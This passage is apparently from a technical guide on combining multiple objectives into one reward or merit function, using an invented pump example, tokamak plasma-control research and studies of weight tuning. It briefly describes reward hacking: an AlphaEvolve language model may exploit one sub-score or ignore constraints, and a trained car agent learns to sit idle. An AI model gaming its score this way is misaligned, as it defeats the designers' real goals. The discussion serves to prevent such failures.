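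At any moment, though, the formula is a weighted sum, and no weighted sum selects D. If $f$ is the flow margin and all multipliers start at zero, B wins. B is too loud, so the noise multiplier rises. At 2.52, B and C tie at 0.37, while D scores only 0.28. Above that, C wins, but its spare noise margin lowers the multiplier until B wins again. The method can switch between B and C indefinitely. If it spends 40 per cent of its time on B and 60 per cent on C, the average noise margin is exactly zero and the average flow margin is 0.37, so the tests are met on average although each pump fails one.

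An average may be acceptable for a controller with a limit on its energy use over many runs, but each customer buys only one pump. To prevent the swing, designers can add a penalty on squared shortfalls to the multiplier terms, which gives an augmented Lagrangian. With the multipliers at zero, D wins when the weight on the squared penalty is above 13.6.

### How plasma controllers combine their terms

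One well-documented compromise between a weighted sum and the smallest margin comes from fusion research. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained controllers in simulation and ran them on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that confines plasma with magnetic fields and a current in the plasma itself. Each controller set the voltages for 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It had to keep several quantities close to their targets at once, such as the plasma current and the plasma's outline, whose target was given as 32 points.

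To compute the reward, the program measures how far each quantity is from its target and converts the error into a quality score between 0 and 1. For the plasma's outline, it first merges the errors at the 32 points into one. It then combines the scores with either a geometric mean or a smoothed version of the smallest score. Degrave and colleagues chose these rules because improving the worst score raises the reward most, while improving the others still raises it somewhat. If the plasma reaches a forbidden state, such as one that breaks an operating limit, the simulated run ends with a large negative reward.

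Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, spell out the scaling. The designer picks a "good" error, which earns the full score of 1, and a "bad" error, which earns 0.1. For an error $x$, the curve works out to

$$r(x) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1 + 19^{\,(x-\text{good})/(\text{bad}-\text{good})}}\right).$$

The original settings for the outline were 0.5 centimetres for good and 5 centimetres for bad. Tracey and colleagues also tried a narrower scale, from 0 to 2.5 centimetres.

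| Error (cm) | Score, 0.5 to 5 cm scale | Score, 0 to 2.5 cm scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

On the wide scale, the controller gets no extra reward for reducing an error below half a centimetre. The narrow scale does reward this, but at an error of 5 centimetres it gives almost no reward and little indication of which direction would reduce the error.

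The scores $x_i$, with weights $w_i$, then go into the combining formula:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i e^{\alpha x_i}}.$$

Tracey and colleagues combine the scores with a function they call SmoothMax, but they use a negative $\alpha$, which makes it a smooth minimum. At $\alpha = 0$ it is a weighted average. Below about −5, they say, the result is nearly equal to the worst score. They add that a strongly negative $\alpha$ removes the incentive to improve anything except the worst score, so the controller explores less.

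The results of their simulations depended heavily on the task. When the controller only had to hold a plasma in its starting shape, the narrow scale cut the outline error, averaged over five training runs, from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres. In a harder task, the controller had to form a "snowflake", a shape with two X-points (places where the magnetic field in the plane of the cross-section is zero), and then bring the points together. For this task, Tracey and colleagues narrowed the scale for the X-points.

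| Training for the snowflake task | X-point error (cm) | Outline error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide scale | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| Wide scale, then more of the same | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Wide scale, then narrow | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Narrow scale from the start | 1.20 | 4.54 |

Controllers that trained on the narrow scale from the start typically failed to bring in the second X-point. Tracey and colleagues attribute this to the combination of the narrow scale and the strongly negative $\alpha$. The X-point score dominated the reward and was close to zero nearly everywhere, so progress on the outline, which might have helped, barely raised the reward. Controllers that began on the wide scale had already learned the shape by the time the scale narrowed. They ended with a slightly larger outline error than those that simply trained for longer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

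### When a smooth minimum goes wrong

A value of $\alpha$ that suits one set of terms may not suit another. With equal weights and $\alpha = -5$, the pump margins give merits of 0.118 for D, 0.057 for A, 0.034 for C and −0.210 for B. This is the same order as the smallest margin gives, but C now has a positive merit although it fails the flow test. The pump's margins mostly lie within a few tenths of one another, which is too close for $\alpha = -5$ to separate them. With $\alpha = -20$, C's merit drops to −0.047.

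The combined merit can also rise when a term gets worse. If C gains 300 grams, its mass margin falls from 0.40 to 0.25, but its merit rises from 0.034 to 0.040. The exponential gives a large margin only a small share of the average. When the margin shrinks, its share grows, which raises the average. With $\alpha = -5$, this happens to any term more than 0.2 above the combined merit. Williams requires the combined merit to move in only one direction as a term improves, but the soft minimum on his list has the same form as this formula and breaks that condition.

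Designers can avoid the reversal by transforming each margin first and then adding:

$$M = -\sum_i e^{-k m_i}.$$

The merit now rises with every margin, steeply when the margin is bad and slowly when it is good. With $k = 10$, D scores −0.91, A −1.69, C −1.86 and B −12.26. The merit is still a sum, but it can select D because the exchange rate between metrics is no longer fixed. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to chatbots. It reshapes each reward using economists' theory of utility before adding the rewards, and reports that human or model judges rated the results more helpful and less harmful than without the change.

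### Later fusion work

Some later controllers kept the smoothed rule. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) used it to combine the plasma current with six measures of shape and position, emphasising those that its controller handled worst. It added a separate penalty for commands that would make a coil's current cross zero repeatedly. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, combined distances in shape and position into a reward that equals 1 when the plasma matches its target shape and falls to 0 as it moves away from it. In experiments on the DIII-D tokamak, their later controllers kept the plasma's outline within 1.5 centimetres of the target and its centre within 1 centimetre.

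The experiments on TCV and DIII-D show that controllers trained on a combined reward can work on real machines. Each experiment tested the simulator, the training method and the reward together, so the results don't establish which combining rule is best.

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest reason for using a smooth minimum: a plain weighted sum lets the controller trade one objective for another. In simulation, the controller has to enlarge a small plasma touching the inner wall of the EAST tokamak and detach it from the wall. Each error $d$ gets a score of $1/(1+(d/\gamma)^2)$, so an error of $\gamma$ scores 0.5 and an error a third as large scores 0.9. A smooth minimum with $\alpha = -5$ combines the scores.

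With the smooth minimum alone, a controller could earn a good reward by holding the plasma against the wall and never attempting the difficult step of detaching it. Adishchev and colleagues therefore add 1 to the reward once the plasma has detached, which in effect gives detachment strict priority over control quality. The combined score before the bonus always lies between 0 and 1, so even a poorly controlled detached plasma earns at least as much as a perfectly controlled plasma on the wall.

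It also reintroduces the trade that the smooth minimum was meant to prevent. Around the moment of detachment, the controller stretches the plasma much faster than its targets specify, and Adishchev and colleagues link this to the bonus, which makes the other terms matter less. Hard limits restrict how far the controller can stray. For example, a run ends if the current is more than 50 kiloamperes from its target. In 1,024 test scenarios, the controller detached the plasma in 86 per cent and kept it detached to the end in 58 per cent. Most failures involved high currents, in a region that may be physically unreachable without extra heating.

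### Where the rule made little difference

The pump example was designed to make the rules disagree, and the choice of rule may matter less in real problems. Williams trained language models on separate scores for qualities such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and compared seven combining rules, including a weighted sum, the worst score, a soft minimum and the geometric mean. GPT-4-Turbo judged the replies from GPT-2-medium, a small early model. All seven rules beat training on a single overall score, but the differences among the seven were indistinguishable from noise.

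One explanation is that the scores conflicted less than the pump's do. If a helpful reply also tends to be relevant and easy to understand, most reasonable formulas will rank it above other replies. Williams found fairly strong correlations between some of the qualities, though sycophancy was only weakly correlated with the rest. The experiment also had no acceptance thresholds, so no reply could fail the way B does. Because it used a small model and an automatic judge, it may have been too coarse to detect a modest difference.

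A team can easily check whether its own problem is like this by scoring the same few dozen candidates under several rules and seeing whether the winner changes.

### Is one number enough?

All these rules produce a single number, and researchers disagree about whether a single number can express everything a designer might want. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a scalar (single-number) reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They wrote that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and they regarded methods with several separate rewards as solutions to special cases.

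In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and colleagues that one reward is a special case of several, not the other way around. They pointed out that a weighted sum misses designs in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that no scalar can represent some preferences, such as a strict priority order. They also argued that relying on one number makes a highly capable AI system more likely to behave unsafely.

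The objection about dents applies to weighted sums but not to all scalars. The smallest margin, for example, is a scalar, and it selects D. The objection about priority orders is correct for continuous quantities. But a team with four pumps can express any ranking of them with the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1. If it records each metric in a limited number of steps, it can also build a priority order from very unequal weights. With a thousand steps per metric, for example, each weight must be about a thousand times the next, and the smaller terms may then have little effect on a learning program.

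Vamplew and colleagues' argument for keeping the separate values is stronger. If the building relaxes its noise limit to 76 decibels, a team that saved each pump's flow, noise and mass can recalculate the merits at once and find that B now passes. If it had saved only the merits, it would have to simulate every pump again. The team can keep the separate values and still give its search a single number.

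Because reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, designers also have to choose whether to combine the scores at each step or combine their totals. For example, a pump controller might earn separate scores for flow and quietness at each of two steps. One plan scores 1 and 0, then 0 and 1. Another scores 0.4 and 0.4 both times. If the reward is the smaller of the two totals, the alternating plan wins by 1 to 0.8. If the program takes the smaller score at each step and adds those, the steady plan wins by 0.8 to 0. Degrave and colleagues combine scores at every step, which makes sense for a plasma that has to stay in good condition at every moment. Williams's general formula combines the totals. The right choice depends on whether the designers want good scores on all the requirements at every step or only in total.

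Abel and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, can't express some tasks. For example, suppose a robot passes through two rooms, turning left or right in each, and the designers want the two turns to match. If each turn in each room has its own reward, the total for left-left plus the total for right-right equals the total for left-right plus the total for right-left, because both sums contain the same four rewards. The two matching plans therefore can't both score higher than the two mixed ones. The designers can fix this by including the first turn in the robot's record of its situation, so that the reward for the second turn can depend on it.

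Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney (2023) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a scalar reward can express a person's preferences only if they satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, plus a condition on how they carry over from one moment to the next. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that if the team prefers D to A and A to B, it likes some gamble between D and B exactly as much as A. A team that would refuse any chance of a loud pump, however small, breaks this axiom. A strict priority order depends on the same refusal, so Vamplew and colleagues' example still holds, but only for people who really would accept no risk.

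Most teams would accept some risk, and their difficulty is choosing the numbers. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues studied tasks in which a robot should reach a goal and avoid obstacles such as lava. The obvious approach is to give lava the lowest reward, ordinary ground a middle one and the goal the highest. They sampled 1,000 reward functions with that ordering for a small grid world. Of these, 90.5 per cent led to behaviour that another policy dominated, meaning that the other policy was at least as good both at reaching the goal early and at putting off the lava, and better at one of them.

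They proved that a stronger condition is enough to prevent this:

$$r_{\text{lava}} < \frac{r_{\text{ground}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, and the middle term is the total reward for wandering on ordinary ground forever. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, each step on ordinary ground earns −0.1 and the goal earns 0. Endless wandering then totals −1. If lava earns −0.5, the rewards still rank lava below ordinary ground and ordinary ground below the goal, but the condition fails, and a robot ten steps from the goal earns more by stepping into the lava at once than by walking to the goal. If lava earns −2, the robot earns more by walking. The condition guarantees that no other policy dominates the resulting one, but the designers must still decide how much risk of lava to accept for a faster route.

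## Setting the trade-off weights

The weights in a merit function set exchange rates between requirements, such as how much danger to accept for a faster route. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls such a rate a value trade-off. Any choice of weights implies these rates, even if the team never thinks about them.

### Weights as exchange rates

Equal weights on the pump's three margins trade flow against noise and mass at rates that follow from the thresholds and that nobody on the team chose. One more litre a minute adds 0.10 to the flow margin, one decibel less adds 1/60 to the noise margin, and one gram less adds 0.0005 to the mass margin. Equal weights therefore let one more litre a minute make up for 6 more decibels, which is a fourfold increase in sound intensity, or for 200 more grams.

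If the building's noise limit drops from 60 to 50 decibels, each decibel becomes worth 1/50 of a margin, and equal weights now trade a litre a minute for 5 decibels. To keep the old rate, the team has to multiply the noise weight by 50/60. In a formula that uses raw measurements, changing units also changes the trade-off. Recording mass in grams instead of kilograms makes the mass term a thousand times larger unless the team divides that term's trade-off weight by a thousand.

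Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking of designs, so weights of 1 and 2 express the same preference as weights of 2 and 4. *SUN* (2026), a system in which a language model adjusts the weights in a robot's reward, includes this point in its instructions to the model. The overall size of the weights can still matter in reinforcement learning, since larger rewards can cause larger and less stable adjustments to the program being trained.

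The British government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in 2024, warns against the common practice of setting weights by how important each metric is. When someone buys a family car, for example, safety is very important, but it should have a low weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe. The guidance gives the worst option on each criterion a score of 0 and the best a score of 100, so when the cars barely differ, those 100 points stand for a tiny difference in safety. It recommends swing weighting, in which the group finds the criterion where the step from worst to best matters most, gives it a weight of 100, and compares the other steps with it. A step that matters half as much gets 50.

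This works for a fixed list of cars. But an automated search designs new cars, and a low weight on safety could lead it to one far more dangerous than any on the list. A team running a search should therefore set its trade-off rates in physical units, such as grams per decibel, and keep them when the range of candidates changes.

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) tested whether people adjust the weight they give an attribute to the range it covers. According to *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000), people compared a $10,000 difference in salary with a difference in holiday of either 10 or 20 days. When they simply rated importance, doubling the days did not raise the weight they gave to holiday. They came closer to doubling that weight when they used swing weights or traded salary directly against holiday.

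### A weight from two equally good designs

To find the rate it wants, the team can look for two pumps that it likes equally. Suppose design A became 2 decibels louder, going from 58 to 60. How much extra flow would make up for that? If the team settles on 1 litre a minute, the changed pump has lost 2/60 = 0.033 of noise margin and gained 0.10 of flow margin, and its merit should equal A's. So

$$w_{\text{noise}} \times 0.033 = w_{\text{flow}} \times 0.10, \qquad \frac{w_{\text{noise}}}{w_{\text{flow}}} = 3.$$

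If the team would also accept 100 extra grams for 1 extra litre a minute of flow, the same calculation gives mass a weight of 0.10 / 0.05 = 2. The weights are then 1 for flow, 3 for noise and 2 for mass.

The team can check the first two comparisons with a third. If a litre a minute is worth 2 decibels and also 100 grams, then 2 decibels should be worth 100 grams. If the team answers 50 grams instead, its three answers are inconsistent.

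Such contradictions are common. Baron cites research in which people would pay only 20 per cent more, on average, for a car safety device that prevented three times as many injuries. In his own survey, he asked 53 people how much more they would pay to buy from a shop an hour closer. Their answers implied that the same hour was worth about $16 when they were buying a $90 CD player and about $29 when they were buying a $270 television. People seem to judge a saving as a proportion of the price. The pump team should ask about grams and decibels, because percentages of a threshold could lead to the same mistake. Baron prefers to show people where their answers conflict and let them resolve it. In earlier studies of health, he and his colleagues found that people did so without serious objection.

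Even when the team answers carefully, the wrong combining rule can select a bad design. With weights of 1, 3 and 2, design C scores 1.25, D 0.80, B 0.75 and A 0.30, so the search returns C, which moves too little water. The team's answers described trades between pumps that meet the requirements, but the weighted sum applies the same rates to pumps that don't.

### Where the pump's choice tips

Suppose the team starts from equal weights, sees that B is too loud and raises the noise weight *w*. B's merit is 1.00 − 0.25*w* + 0.25, and C's is −0.05 + 0.167*w* + 0.40. The two are equal when 0.90 = 0.417*w*, which gives *w* = 2.16.

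| Noise weight (invented pumps) | A | B | C | D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.45 | B |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 | B |
| 2.16 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | B and C tie |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.55 | C |

The search returns a pump that is too loud when the weight is below 2.16 and one that is too weak when it is above. A and D never score highest, because a blend of B and C beats them under any weights. Someone who tracks only the noise would see it fall from 75 to 50 decibels as the weight passes 2.16, and might conclude that the new weight had worked.

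A penalty behaves differently, because a large enough one selects a passing pump. Suppose the team wants the lightest pump and scores each design by its mass margin minus $\mu$ times its total shortfall in flow and noise. C scores $0.40 - 0.05\mu$, and D, which has no shortfall, scores 0.25. D therefore scores higher once $\mu$ exceeds $(0.40 - 0.25) / 0.05 = 3$.

The general rule is that the penalty weight must exceed the failing design's advantage divided by its shortfall:

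$$\mu > \frac{f_{\text{fail}} - f_{\text{pass}}}{S_{\text{fail}}}.$$

Here $f$ is the quality to improve, $S_{\text{fail}}$ is the failing design's total shortfall, and $f_{\text{pass}}$ is the value of $f$ for the best design that passes. The condition has to hold for every failing design the search might find.

The required weight can change when the team edits another part of the specification. If the team adds the minimum wall thickness of 1.0 millimetre, D fails and A becomes the best passing pump, with a mass margin of 0.05. C's advantage is then 0.35, so the penalty weight has to exceed 7. With a weight of 4, which was a sensible choice before the edit, the team would now get C.

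The smaller a pump's shortfall, the larger the penalty weight needed to rank it below a passing pump. A pump like C that moved 9.9 litres a minute would have a shortfall of only 0.01, and the penalty weight would have to exceed 35 for A to beat it. The team can't list every such pump in advance, but it can calculate a weight that is large enough for any shortfall of at least 0.01. A pump's mass can't be negative, so the mass margin can't exceed 1, and for a passing pump it can't be below 0. A penalty weight above 1 / 0.01 = 100 therefore ranks any passing pump above every pump with a total shortfall of 0.01 or more.

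A very large penalty weight, such as a million, can make the search itself work badly. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tried penalty weights from 100 to 1,000 on a controller that had to reach a required final state. At 100, the penalty was too weak to steer the controller toward that state. At 1,000, the updates were so erratic that training became unstable. Weights in between gave the best results.

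### When doing nothing scores best

A weight can also be so low that the best policy is to ignore the task. In *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Nguyen (2018) trained a program to drive a simulated car out of a valley. The engine is too weak to climb the right-hand slope directly, so the car has to reverse up the left-hand slope first to gain speed. The program loses one point for every time step, one for each step spent accelerating backwards and one for each step spent accelerating forwards. An attempt ends when the car escapes or after 100 steps.

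Nguyen tried six sets of weights on these three penalties. With the three sets that gave time a weight of zero, the program learned never to use the accelerator. The car stayed in the valley, and its total weighted penalty was zero.

A small positive weight on time can have the same result. If an escape takes 60 steps, 50 of them accelerating, it scores −60*t* − 50*a*, where *t* is the weight on time and *a* is the weight on acceleration in either direction. Sitting still until a 100-step limit scores −100*t*. Escaping is better only if 40*t* is greater than 50*a*, so *t* must be more than 1.25 times *a*. With a limit of 200 steps, a ratio of 0.36 would be enough, because sitting still would score −200*t*. If the program discounts later rewards, the ratio has to be higher, because it uses the fuel early and saves the time late.

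Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* (2026 version) covers two related risks for AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them. The first arises when the score is a weighted sum of three sub-scores. AlphaEvolve may concentrate entirely on one that it can raise and ignore the other two. The document recommends lowering that sub-score's weight, allowing two or three trial runs for calibration and working out a few sample scores beforehand. The second risk arises when the score subtracts a penalty for broken constraints, but solutions that ignore the constraints still score higher than those that obey them. The document recommends raising the penalty weight substantially and, if the problem persists, adding to the problem description that solutions breaking the constraint are invalid whatever they score.

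Lowering the dominant weight, the one on flow, would not help the pump team because it only changes the choice from B to C. The advice on penalties does fit the pump, and the rule above defines "substantially" numerically. The written warning may change which programs the language model proposes, but it doesn't change the score. If the model breaks the constraint anyway, the evaluator will still rank the result first, so the team should also make the evaluator reject such results.

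### Tuning by hand

Most people set weights by trying some, looking at the result and trying again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward that way. Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people do it in hour-long sessions. All 30 had studied or used reinforcement learning, and they ranged from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher.

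In the task, a simulated creature lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for it to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the reward for a step spent in each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. Without discounting, the total reward is the sum of these four rewards, each multiplied by the number of steps spent in its condition, so the rewards act as trade-off weights on the creature's time.

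Of the 30 participants, 53 per cent submitted rewards that failed to express the task: in at least one layout, the best policy under the reward did worse than it should. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed only when they were in opposite ones. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because each step there earns 0.3, while a trip to the food risks becoming thirsty as well and getting −1.

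That participant had ranked the four conditions from worst to best and spread the numbers between −1 and 1. Booth and colleagues heard similar reasoning from 83 per cent of participants, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. This reasoning repeats the importance mistake, because it bases the numbers on how good each condition seems without considering how much of one the creature would trade for another.

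Booth and colleagues also found that participants fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm. They trained new agents on every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. This can happen even to careful people, because someone who tests each reward with a single algorithm keeps the one that algorithm learns from fastest, and another algorithm may learn little from it.

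Experiments without participants showed the same thing. One reward kept the creature free of hunger for about 232,000 steps of training with the algorithm DDQN, but for only 107 steps with another algorithm, A2C. This was an extreme case. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000 steps. Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a simpler algorithm did with them, then changed the algorithm's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, so the ranking under one discount factor was almost useless for predicting the ranking under the other.

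These results come from one toy problem and short sessions, and the retraining used standard settings instead of the participants' own. But the game has only four numbers to choose, and real rewards often have more. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two separate rewards, one to define the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn it. Anyone who changes the algorithm can then retune the second without changing the first.

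Better feedback may make hand tuning easier. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon landing. All 11 watched 15 pairs of video clips, knew which landing in each pair an expert preferred and could see the total reward that their weights gave each clip. Six also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well their weights reproduced the expert's choices. Programs trained on these six people's weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five people's. With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was still slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it.

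### Sweeping the weights

In a sweep, the team plans several sets of weights instead of guessing, and runs the search once with each set. It has to compare the resulting designs by flow, noise and mass rather than merit, because merits calculated with different weights are on different scales.

The number of runs needed to test every combination of weights rises quickly with the number of terms. Since only the ratios between weights matter, the team can fix one weight at 1 and vary the others. With five values for each, three terms need 25 runs and eight terms need 78,125. In reinforcement learning, each run means training a program from scratch. *MENTOR* (2025), which trains language models to use software tools, therefore rules out an exhaustive search. Instead, it monitors each term during training and adjusts the weights when one term dominates the others or training becomes unstable.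 It then checks the final three weights by varying one at a time.

Varying one weight at a time can miss useful combinations. In the controller experiments with penalties from 100 to 1,000, the improvement depended on the combination of the penalty and a second weight.

A sweep is also useful after the team has chosen its weights, because it shows how sensitive the ranking is to them. In the British guidance's worked example, raising the weight on one criterion from 50 to 60 per cent, and lowering the weights on two others to compensate, moves the winner to second place. If the people choosing the weights disagree by that much, the ranking doesn't establish which of the top two options is better.

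Even the best weights may not be enough if the terms are poor. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used a language model to write rewards for a racing game. Reweighting could make the scores from nearly all of these rewards, including those that trained bad drivers, correlate almost perfectly with the scores from a good reward. Retraining drivers on reweighted versions improved performance in one case, but in another the new weights were not enough.

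### Asking people to choose between outcomes

In the third step of Shi and Knox's method, each choice between two outcomes rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose the pump team knows only that the noise weight is between 0 and 10 times the flow weight. A change of 6 decibels is 0.10 of noise margin, so at the middle ratio of 5 it is worth 0.50 of flow margin, or 5 litres a minute. The team then chooses between 6 decibels less noise and 5 litres a minute more flow.

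| Question (invented) | Answer | Remaining range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 litres a minute more, or 6 decibels less? | More flow | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 litres a minute more, or 6 decibels less? | Less noise | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 litres a minute more, or 6 decibels less? | More flow | 2.5 to 3.75 |

Ten such questions narrow the ratio to within about 0.01. With more terms, the possible weights fill a region with flat sides. Each question makes a flat cut through a central point of that region, and the answer shows which side to keep. The outcomes in a question don't have to come from real designs, so the method can always construct a suitable pair and round the figures to make them easier to compare.

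The number of questions grows in proportion to $n \log \kappa$, where $n$ is the number of terms, $\kappa = nR/\epsilon$, $R$ is the size of the starting region and $\epsilon$ is the error the team will tolerate. Greater precision takes relatively few extra questions, because each tenfold reduction in the tolerance adds the same number. Doubling the number of terms slightly more than doubles the total. For eight terms and a tolerance of a thousandth of the starting size, $n \log_2 \kappa$ is about 104, and the real count is some constant multiple of that.

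The guarantee assumes that the answers are consistent with a single set of weights. Suppose the team's true ratio is 3 but someone answers the second question wrongly. The method then keeps the range from 0 to 2.5, and every later question falls inside it. The team answers these correctly, always choosing less noise, and the method converges on 2.5. No contradiction appears, because no later question tests the discarded range. Shi and Knox count this lack of contradictions as an advantage, but given how often people contradict themselves in Baron's experiments, it would be worth repeating a few early questions.

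For the same reason, the method can't show that a weighted sum is the wrong rule. No weights can reproduce the pump team's preference for A over both B and C, but each cut passes through the middle of the remaining region, so some weights always remain, whatever the team answers. Muslimani and colleagues' score compares the weights with a fixed set of choices, so it would reveal the problem by staying below 1. They also propose learning the weights directly by maximising a smoothed version of the score. They prove that, in the limit where the smoothing disappears, wrong answers don't change the best weights as long as each answer is more likely right than wrong.

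### Weights that change during the search

With Lagrange multipliers, the team sets only the thresholds, and the search adjusts the weights. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to programs that must cope with disturbances. Methods for training such programs usually add a robustness term with a fixed weight, which users find through a sweep. The paper instead sets a minimum for worst-case performance and adjusts the weight until the program reaches it.

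*Adaptive Shot Allocation for Recursive QAOA via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used such a weight to train a program to save measurements in a quantum-computing algorithm while aiming for a success rate of 95 per cent. The weight on failures rose steadily from 2.0 to about 3.1 during training, and the success rate stayed near its target. On problems it had not trained on, the program used 36 per cent fewer measurements.

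The weight can also react too late. The usual rule adds up past violations, so the weight stays high after the behaviour has recovered. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the resulting swings and overshoot, which lead programs to break their constraints during training. Their remedy, borrowed from control engineering, makes the weight respond to the current violation and how fast it is changing, as well as to the accumulated total. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) mentions a four-legged robot whose training with adaptive weights still broke constraints, possibly because of this delay. Such violations are expensive on a real robot, though harmless in a simulation.

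Studies that compare adaptive weights with fixed ones disagree. *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that, early in training, a fixed penalty weight of 1 interfered with a program's main job of repairing images, while adaptive weights interfered much less. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) found that a fixed weight did as well as an adaptive one on one test problem and better on another. It attributes the difference to noise, because the adaptive weight depends on unreliable early estimates of how many designs pass. An adaptive weight is therefore most useful when the team can measure violations accurately and doesn't know a good fixed value.

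### Tuning in an outer loop

A pass-or-fail test can be used to choose the weights, even though it gives a search too little guidance. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called MORSE. An engineer writes a test of success, such as whether a robot covers a set distance without exceeding a torque limit, and a list of helpful terms, such as a reward for speed. An inner loop trains the robot on a weighted sum of the terms, and an outer loop changes the weights to make the trained robot pass the test more often.

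The outer loop makes small adjustments to the weights in whichever direction seems to raise the success rate, but it can get stuck at a local peak. When Xie and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with about 100 different sets of weights, they found many separate peaks in performance, with poor weights in between. If progress stalls, MORSE may jump to a set of weights unlike those it has tried, though a jump becomes less likely as the success rate rises. After a jump, it also resets the robot's policy so that behavior learned under the previous weights doesn't distort the trial.

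In an early test, a program had to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to the right. Adjusting the weights only in small steps gave a success rate of 30 per cent. Adding regular resets of the weights raised it to 50 per cent, about as good as the best weights from a grid search. Regular resets can also do harm by discarding weights that already work. On artificial test functions with a maximum of 1, resetting on a fixed schedule averaged 0.50, never resetting averaged 0.66, and MORSE's rule averaged 0.87. Choosing the new weights at random, with the same timing as MORSE, averaged 0.84, so on these functions most of the gain came from the timing of the resets.

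Xie and colleagues then tested MORSE on eight simulated robot tasks with two to nine reward terms. It did better than small adjustments alone and about as well as weights hand-tuned by experts. Each run took less than an hour and a half on one graphics card. Xie and colleagues warn that very large numbers of terms remain difficult and that the inner loop must finish learning before the outer loop evaluates the weights.

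One weakness of the comparison with experts is that Xie and colleagues set limits on quantities such as torque by first training robots with the expert weights and measuring what those robots did. For some tasks, they chose the whole success test so that the expert-trained robot would pass more than 90 per cent of the time. The experiments show that MORSE can recover good weights given a suitable test, but a team with a new machine has no expert-trained robot to derive one from. If the pump team's test covered only flow, noise and mass, an outer loop could raise the penalty weight past 3 and stop at D, whose wall would crack.

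## What happens when the weights are wrong

In the invented pump example, a merit function with a penalty weight of 1 ranks the loud pump B above A. This mistake does no harm if the search never finds B. A stronger search is more likely to find it, so the mistake can start to matter when the team buys more computing time.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable programs do worse on the true objective when the reward is faulty. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic with a few computer-driven cars, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. They paired each faulty reward with a "true" reward, which stood for what the designers want. They trained programs on the faulty reward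 and scored them on the true one. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural network that chose the actions, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

### Nine faulty rewards

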